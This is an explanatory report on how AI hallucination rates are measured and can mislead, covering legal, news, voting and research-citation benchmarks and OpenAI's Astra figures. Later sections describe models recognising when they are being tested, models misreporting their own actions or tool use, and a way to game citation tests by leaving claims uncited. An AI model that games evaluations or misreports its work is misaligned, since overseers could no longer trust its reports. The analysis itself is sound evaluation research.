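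1. Extract claims that the answer supports with a citation. The test uses up to five claims from each answer.
2. Search for the cited source in up to five rounds, typically opening as many as two web pages and one PDF per round.
3. Pick out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words in total.
4. Decide whether the cited work exists and matches the citation, and whether it supports the claim.

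A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. Hallucination here means a lack of support in the cited source, so a true claim with a wrong citation counts. The judge's instructions are especially strict for legal claims. A citation with the wrong year fails, and so does a claim that the source only partly supports. An admission that the model would need to look something up does not count. The test leaves out claims without a citation, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by leaving doubtful claims uncited, against its instructions.

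Two postgraduate students checked the judge's work, which took them about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the decisions about support. The judge's results matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of support decisions. When OpenAI's model with web search was used as the judge, the figures were 98.0% and 84.9%, at about three times the cost.

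A 12% disagreement matters a good deal if most of it goes in one direction. The judge opens whole documents but bases its verdict on selected passages, so it may miss the relevant page and call a supported claim unsupported. If every disagreement were of this kind, the reported rates for research questions would be about 12 percentage points too high. The test is therefore better at showing large differences between models than at measuring any one model's exact rate.

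Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks each answer as a whole for packages, versions and functions that do not exist. For example, an answer might call read_jsonl, a function that the Python library pandas does not have. A single mistake makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. The overall average combines this share of faulty answers with the shares of faulty claims in the other three fields.

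### What web search corrected

Web search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Research | Medicine | Law | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
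| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 96.9 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

With search, Opus improved most on research and medicine, where the questions concern the contents of particular documents. It did slightly worse on coding, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. Each company's larger and newer models generally had lower error rates. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are more useful for seeing which errors remain after a search than for estimating how often a current assistant errs.

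For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report wrong references and unsupported claims separately. Search cut the share of Opus's claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source. The table shows the percentage of claims that cite a real, correctly identified work that does not support them, calculated by subtracting wrong references from all hallucinations.

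| Model, research questions | Wrong reference | Right reference, claim unsupported | Right reference, claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

Search nearly eliminated wrong references for both models, but almost half of GPT-5.2's claims were still attributed to real papers that didn't support them. A reader who only checks that each cited paper exists would catch about 24% of Opus's hallucinated claims and 12% of GPT-5.2's, and would have to open the papers to find the rest.

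Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are easier for models because they appear in many places online, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. In programming, models similarly made more errors about how functions work than about the names of packages. Most models also made fewer errors in Python than in the less widely used Scala and Elixir.

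The choice of sources may explain part of the difference between the two models. Claude cited encyclopedias and similar pages much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. A model can read a whole encyclopedia article and repeat its contents, and the judge can easily check the result. Citing the original paper is better scholarship, but the model has more chances to make a mistake.

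### Later turns, more reasoning and obscure subjects

In law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more common as the conversation went on. The model's input for each reply includes its earlier answers, and it may treat an invented citation in them as fact. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references (20%) in later answers, and DeepSeek Reasoner repeated 16 of 433 (about 4%). Most incorrect references were not repeated, so repetition probably explains only part of the increase. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the model playing the user was instructed to ask something specific. In programming, where follow-ups often narrowed the task to a single function, the hallucination rate fell from one turn to the next.

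Reasoning before answering helped some models but not others. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings. More reasoning also led to more detailed answers. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different works without reasoning and 920 at the high setting, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Changing the randomness of sampling made almost no difference in the two models that Fan and colleagues tried.

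They then asked 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. Some were about real but obscure items, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6* by the artist Abir Karmakar, and others were about invented ones, such as *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by "Aisha K. Belmonte". For both artworks and research papers, the models abstained more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real.

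A plausible explanation is that an obscure item appears in the training data, but not enough for the model to recall the fact. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can lead Claude to answer even when it can't recall the fact. A guess about a real item also has some chance of being right, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives would require. A test that uses only invented names, like the Hong Kong bookstore Storyhouse, can therefore overstate how well a model handles the limits of its knowledge.

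### Legal research tools

Many of HalluHard's legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers in the United States. These tools retrieve cases and statutes from the publishers' own databases before answering. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

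Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it said something false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so on about a third. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval clearly reduced hallucinations, but not enough to justify the advertising if readers took it to mean the answers would be correct.

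HalluHard's results show that a link to a real document does little to guarantee a correct answer, but the phrase "hallucination-free linked citations" can be read as promising only such a link. In one example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real Supreme Court decision on abortion, although the Court had overruled it in 2022. A link to *Casey* would work even though the answer misstated current law. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, accepted a question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, and added further false information.

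The two tools with similar hallucination rates differed greatly in usefulness. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI's responses to more than 60% were incomplete (refusals or answers without a proper source). Excluding incomplete responses, more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. As with AA-Omniscience, we need to know how often a tool answers to interpret its error rate.

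Magesh and colleagues tested the products in 2024, and the companies have changed them since. We also cannot compare the 2024 results directly with the 33.0% that Opus 4.5 scored on law in HalluHard, even though many of the questions are the same. Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers, while Fan and colleagues graded separate claims over three turns.

### Answers about the news

The BBC has organised two tests of how chatbots answer questions about current events. In the first, according to Tech.co's *Study*, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had access to the BBC's website. Journalists and subject experts at the BBC judged that 51% of the answers had significant issues. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% contained factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates.

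For the second test, in 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) brought together public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue of any kind. Serious problems with sources affected 31% of answers, and major problems with accuracy affected 20%. An answer that reports an event correctly but attributes it to the wrong broadcaster has a sourcing problem, but not necessarily an accuracy problem. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that about 45% of the responses contained errors, but that figure combines several kinds of problem.

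A bad attribution can damage the reputation of a broadcaster that never made the claim, and it prevents the reader from checking the answer. But the 20% figure is a better starting point than the 45% for judging how often the assistants misreport the news, because the 45% includes reference failures, in HalluHard's terms.

The second test added many languages, countries and broadcasters. Because its questions and graders were different, the fall from 51% to 45% does not measure progress.

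### The same questions every day

A chatbot can give a correct answer one day and a wrong one the next, because sampling is random, search results change and developers update their products. Asking each question once cannot reveal this. The fact-checkers at Full Fact therefore put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes an earlier trial with false claims, in which the fact-checkers found dozens of major errors.

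Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, gives the first results from ten weeks of testing with 22 questions. Some are simple and factual, while others concern disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff graded the answers by hand on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and what they call civic responsibility, which covers balance and whether an answer spreads misinformation.

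Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. The errors were often about time or place. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact also found inconsistent sourcing and a few clearly inconsistent responses, including one case where a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

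A rule stated without its exceptions can be hard to classify as true or false. The British consumer organisation Which? found examples in AI assistants' travel advice. Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen states, but this applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not need. A checker that looks for a supporting passage could accept such statements, because a page about visa applicants may contain almost the same words. It would also have to check whether the rule applies to the person asking.

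Repeating 22 questions shows how consistent a chatbot's answers are, but it does not make the questions a broad sample. Asking all of them daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but on only 22 subjects. Suppose one chatbot is always wrong on two of the questions and always right on the other 20, while another answers each question correctly on ten days out of eleven. Both are accurate 91% of the time, but only the second chatbot's users would benefit from asking again on another day.

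### Questions about voting

Questions about voting are a demanding test because the rules vary by place and change between elections, and there is little time to correct a wrong answer. For *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, the Reuters Institute put 100 questions to three chatbots before the British general election of July 2024. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Google's Gemini often declined. A refusal doesn't misinform voters, but they have to look elsewhere for the deadline or the polling place.

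When chatbots do answer, an average over several of them can hide large differences in accuracy. Suppose seven chatbots each answer 100 questions about how to vote, and one gets 40 wrong and the other six get 5 wrong each. The overall error rate is 10%, which is twice the rate for each of the six and a quarter of the rate for the seventh. A voter who uses only one chatbot needs the error rate for that chatbot.

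The result can also depend on how testers reach the model. Through a developer interface, they may get it without the instructions and tools that come with the consumer product, and a model without search cannot look up a recent change to a deadline. Testers have to ask at least some of the questions on the public website or app to find out what answers voters get. If the developer later changes the product, testers have to repeat the questions to find out whether the answers have improved.

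### Court filings with invented citations

Invented legal citations have also turned up in real cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Since 2025 Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, has kept a public database of such cases. The New York Times reported that it contained 509 cases by early November 2025 (*Vigilante Lawyers Expose the Rising Tide of A.I. Slop in Court Filings*, 2025).

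The number shows that invented citations are common enough to trouble courts, and that some lawyers file citations without looking them up. We can't use it to calculate how often models invent citations, because we would need to divide the number of invented citations by the total that models produced for lawyers, and nobody knows either figure. The database leaves out inventions that a lawyer removed before filing and those that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. It also counts cases rather than citations, and one filing may contain many false ones.

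The count can also rise while models improve. If ten times as many lawyers use a model and its error rate halves, bad filings will increase fivefold, provided lawyers check their work as carefully as before. Courts and opposing lawyers have also become more alert to invented citations, so they may now report cases they would once have missed or treated as ordinary mistakes.

The errors in filings that reach the database are also likely to be the easiest to prove. A judge who cannot find a cited decision in any law report has good reason to suspect that it does not exist. When the decision is real but does not support the argument, the mistake looks much like one a lawyer might make without AI. In HalluHard's research questions, once models could search, they misrepresented real sources more often than they invented them. To estimate how often real decisions are misrepresented in court, someone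 would have to draw a random sample of filings, find out which ones lawyers had prepared with AI, and read every decision they cite.

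## What can make a reliability figure misleading

Two very different hallucination rates for one new model appeared within a week in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% on AA-Omniscience. The table adds a third test, from the model's system card, and the previous model's results.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
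|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal benchmark | Not defined in the announcement | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| AA-Omniscience, highest effort | A wrong answer, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 51% | 92% |
| Search tool unavailable, highest effort | Not telling the user that the tool was unavailable | 1.6% | 77.8% |

All three figures can be correct because they measure different things. Even within AA-Omniscience, the error rate depends heavily on the denominator. On the original version of the test by Jackson and colleagues, Astra's net score at the high setting was 44. A model with that score and a 51% hallucination rate would have answered about 63% of the questions correctly and 19% wrongly. About 23% of the answers it gave would be wrong, if we ignore partly correct ones. A headline could therefore report the same performance as 51%, 23% or 19%.

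Even a tiny model can get a very low rate by abstaining, as MiniCPM5-1B did with 1%, the lowest on that version. Search also has a large effect, as GPT-4o's SimpleQA scores with and without it show.

Reasoning effort also affects the comparison. Artificial Analysis reports Astra's rate at one effort setting, but OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort", which for an error rate presumably means the lowest. Picking the best of several noisy results makes a model look better than it is. If a model's true error rate is 5% at each of five settings, and each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point, the lowest of the five will average about 3.8%.

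### Claims or whole responses

A tester can count either false claims or the responses that contain them. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, shows both.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

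o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when accuracy is measured per claim, but slightly less accurate when it is measured per response. GPT-5 (main) had 26% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o and 44% fewer responses with a major error, so a company could truthfully advertise either reduction.

Readers often see a percentage without its denominator. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, reports hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 models. If these rates come from AA-Omniscience, which the same chapter covers, the 94% is a share of the questions that a model did not get right, not of all its answers.

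### Errors in the answer key

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asks models for a biography of its author, Martin Monperrus, who checked every statement personally to try to remove doubt about the correct answers. The reported results are still inconsistent. GPT-4 has eight incorrect facts in the text but seven in the table, and the text mentions 29 models while the table lists 33.

Errors in the answer key matter most when models are accurate. Suppose that 3% of the reference answers are wrong, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, and that one model gets 1% of questions wrong and another gets 4% wrong. If the judge follows the key, their reported error rates will be about 4% and 7%. The second model makes four times as many mistakes as the first, but its reported error rate is less than twice as high.

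Test designers can look for errors in the answer key by re-examining questions on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the key. They should also re-examine a random sample of the other questions. Otherwise they will correct only the errors that lower the models' scores, not those that raise them.

### Questions seen in training

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can repeat them without being reliable on new ones, a problem called contamination. OpenAI suspects contamination in ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39% on a version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the newer version has only 20 flaws and some may be impossible to exploit fully.

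Fresh questions and private questions both help guard against memorisation. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the rest private. A model that had memorised the published questions should do better on them. Across 86 models in October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and that scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence that training on the published questions did not distort the ranking, although a leak that affected both sets equally would not show up in this comparison.

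A recall test is contaminated when a model has learned the test's own questions, because its score may not reflect how well it recalls the other facts users will ask about. Learning a fact from a textbook is not contamination, since the test is meant to measure what the model has learned.

### Tests that become too easy

According to Stanford HAI, models now reach near-maximum scores within months on tests that designers expected to stay difficult for years. Once most models answer nearly every question correctly, the remaining differences between their scores may come mainly from chance and faulty questions.

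Replacing or removing easy questions restores the differences between models' scores but makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its net score is 40. If the designers remove 30 questions that it answered correctly, the same model's net score falls to 14 and the share of questions it gets wrong rises from 20% to 29%. Its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate excludes correct answers. When Artificial Analysis removed easy questions in October, it handled this problem well by publishing models' net scores on both versions.

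### Correcting for a judge's errors

Monperrus also had five models look for falsehoods in the biographies. Each model received a list of the false statements already found by hand, so it only had to recognise them. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Judge | Known falsehoods it found | Flags that were correct | Flags per 100 known falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 25% | 134 |
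| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 61% | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 65% | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 72% | 128 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 99% | 89 |

GPT-5.2 would report about 50% more falsehoods than Gemini 3 Pro, although both found the same share of the real ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's total was close to the true number only because it raised nearly as many false alarms as it missed falsehoods.

If we know how often a judge errs, we can correct the total. Let π be the true share of false claims, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The share that the judge reports as false is

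r = πd + (1 − π)f

Suppose 5% of claims are false, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 8% of the true ones. It then reports 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.121, or 12.1%. Most of this comes from false alarms, since there are 19 true claims for every false one. Solving the equation for π gives

π = (r − f) / (d − f)

which here is (0.121 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.041 / 0.82, or 5%.

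The correction depends on our estimates of d and f. In the table, the judge's real rates are still 90% and 8%, but the tester assumes different rates.

| Assumed rates | Estimate when 5% of claims are false | Estimate when 40% are false |
|---|---|---|
| Detection 90%, false alarms 8% (correct) | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Detection 90%, false alarms 10% | 2.6% | 38.5% |
| Detection 80%, false alarms 8% | 5.7% | 45.6% |

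When hallucinations are rare, the estimate of their rate is much more sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate (f) than to errors in the detection rate (d). If the true hallucination rate is π, a small error in f shifts the estimate by about (1 − π)/(d − f) times the error, and a small error in d shifts it by about π/(d − f) times the error. At a true rate of 5%, these factors are 1.16 and 0.06, so overestimating f by two points nearly halves the estimate, while underestimating d by ten points barely changes it. Testers therefore need to know the false-alarm rate more precisely as models improve.

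If d and f are the same for two models, the judge's errors don't change their ranking, because the reported difference is (d − f) times the true one. The errors do distort the ratio between the two rates. If a new model halves the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, this judge's figure falls only from 12.1% to about 10.1%. The ranking can be wrong if the judge makes different errors on different models' answers, for example because it prefers its own writing.

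### How many claims people have checked

Testers usually estimate a judge's error rates by having people check some of its verdicts. Suppose they check 200 true claims and find that the judge wrongly flagged 16, or 8%. With a 95% margin of error, the false-alarm rate could be from about 4.2% to 11.8%. If the judge reported a hallucination rate of 12.1%, the corrected rate could be from 0.4% to 9.2%, even if we knew the detection rate exactly.

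To estimate a false-alarm rate of 8% to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 2,800 true claims. At the pace of HalluHard's two annotators, that would take more than 200 hours. Without this check, a developer cannot reliably distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 4%. The correction requires both of the judge's error rates, not only how often the judge agreed with people.

### Sampling error

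Even a perfect judge leaves sampling error, because a test covers only some of the claims a model might make. If a proportion p of n independent claims are false, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,500 claims and a rate of 30%, this is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/1,500), or about 2.3 percentage points in either direction.

Claims from the same conversation are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the question or relies on a bad source may make several false claims in a row. If each conversation contains m claims, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same conversation, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 100 conversations of 15 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.95 and the margin is about 4.5 points. If every conversation were entirely right or entirely wrong, the 1,500 claims would provide only as much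 information as 100 independent claims, and the margin would be 9 points.

OpenAI's 2025 chart suggests that errors cluster in certain responses. GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per response, and 12.9% of those claims were incorrect. If the errors were independent, about 66% of responses would contain at least one, but only 20.6% contained a major one. Part of this gap must come from leaving out minor errors, but the chart does not show how much. A tester can account for clustering by calculating the margin of error from differences between whole conversations, and can reduce that margin by using more conversations rather than more claims from each.

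### Results that change

Full Fact's daily questions showed that a chatbot's answers can change from one day to the next. Monperrus asked each model for only one biography and counted no false statements from GPT-5 in August 2025, two from GPT-5.1 in November and none from GPT-5.2 in December. One biography per model is too few to tell whether the models differed or chance produced the pattern. If a biography contains 20 independent claims and all are true, the model's error rate could still be as high as 14%.

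Published figures can change too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra announcement. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% in one from about three hours later and 4.2% again the next day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. That much noise is about as large as Astra's rate.

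Small changes to a test can also have large effects. When OpenAI first tested the models without a working search tool, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. On what OpenAI calls a slightly updated version of the test, the published rates were 77.8% and 1.6%, a ratio of nearly 49. The ratio is very sensitive to a rate close to zero, so the two rates are more informative than their ratio.

Repeating the whole test several times and publishing the spread of scores would show how much of a difference between scores is noise. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies revising a score should report what changed in the assessment.

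### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently with real users. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release. At the second-highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour, given how often its reasoning mentioned being tested and the short time available for testing.

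Apollo was looking for deception and sabotage, not factual errors. Recognising a recall test cannot give a model a fact it never learned, but it could make the model abstain more often than it would in an ordinary conversation, which would lower its hallucination rate.

Tests built from real conversations are harder for models to recognise. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Among the tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks, so stated recognition does not explain the difference. This check cannot detect recognition that a model does not write down, which Anthropic's researchers have found in the activations of a Claude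 model.

### Missing human baselines

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same task. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34%, even with web access, so Astra's 96% on the hardest part of the test is impressive. OpenAI gives no results for people or other companies' models on its hallucination benchmark, so a rate of 4.2% could be much better or much worse than a careful librarian's.

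For a fair human baseline, people must get the same questions, tools and scoring rules as the model, and graders must mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The baseline also depends on who is tested. On GPQA, for example, experts score higher than non-experts.

### What OpenAI's claim about Astra establishes

The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. The benchmark may count something other than false statements about the world, which is how readers would probably understand the figure. OpenAI's announcement lists it among the alignment tests, next to tests of whether a model circumvents restrictions. The announcement also describes a "capability-hallucination" evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do. The drop from 12.2% to 4.2% is a similar ratio (2.9), so the two may be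 the same test, although OpenAI does not say so. If they are, the 4.2% covers errors such as falsely claiming to have used a tool, not wrong dates or invented books.

The system card's test of factual errors uses conversations that users had flagged, and OpenAI warns that error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. The selection may also favour the new model. Suppose two models are equally accurate but consistently get different questions wrong. If the prompts come from the older model's reported errors, the newer one will appear more accurate. The card does not say which earlier models the conversations came from, so we cannot tell how much this helped Astra.

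The card's description of the test does not identify the judge, give its error rates, or state whether the models could search. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that it contains "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. That number also affects the precision of the announced rates. If each rate came from 100 independent items, the 8-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points. With 1,000 items, the margin would be 2.4 points.

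An imperfect judge could have made the improvement look larger or smaller than it was. If the judge caught 90% of errors and wrongly flagged 3% of correct items, the true error rates would be about 1.4% and 10.6%, an improvement of more than sevenfold. If the judge was more lenient towards Astra's style, the true improvement would be smaller than reported.

Results from outside OpenAI support the direction of the claim. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 41 points lower than Sol's and its accuracy was 4 points higher, so Astra did not achieve the lower rate just by abstaining more and getting fewer questions right. This is good evidence that Astra makes fewer false statements than Sol when it answers difficult questions from memory. It does not confirm the 4.2% figure or show how often Astra misleads someone who uses it with search.

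### What a reliability claim must state

For others to check a reliability claim, it must state:

- what counts as an error, such as a false statement, a claim its source does not support, or a false report of the model's own actions;
- whether the rate is per claim, response or question, and how it treats abstentions and partly correct answers;
- how many prompts there were, where they came from, how the testers selected them, and whether the model could have trained on them;
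- the exact version of the model, the date, the reasoning setting, the instructions and the tools, including search;
- how many times the testers ran the test, and whether the figure is an average or the best result;
- who or what judged the answers, with the judge's detection and false-alarm rates for each model and the number of verdicts that people checked;
- the margin of error, allowing for claims that come from the same conversation;
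- how often the model showed signs of recognising the test;
- how other models and people did under the same conditions;
- any changes to the questions, scoring or published figures since the first release.
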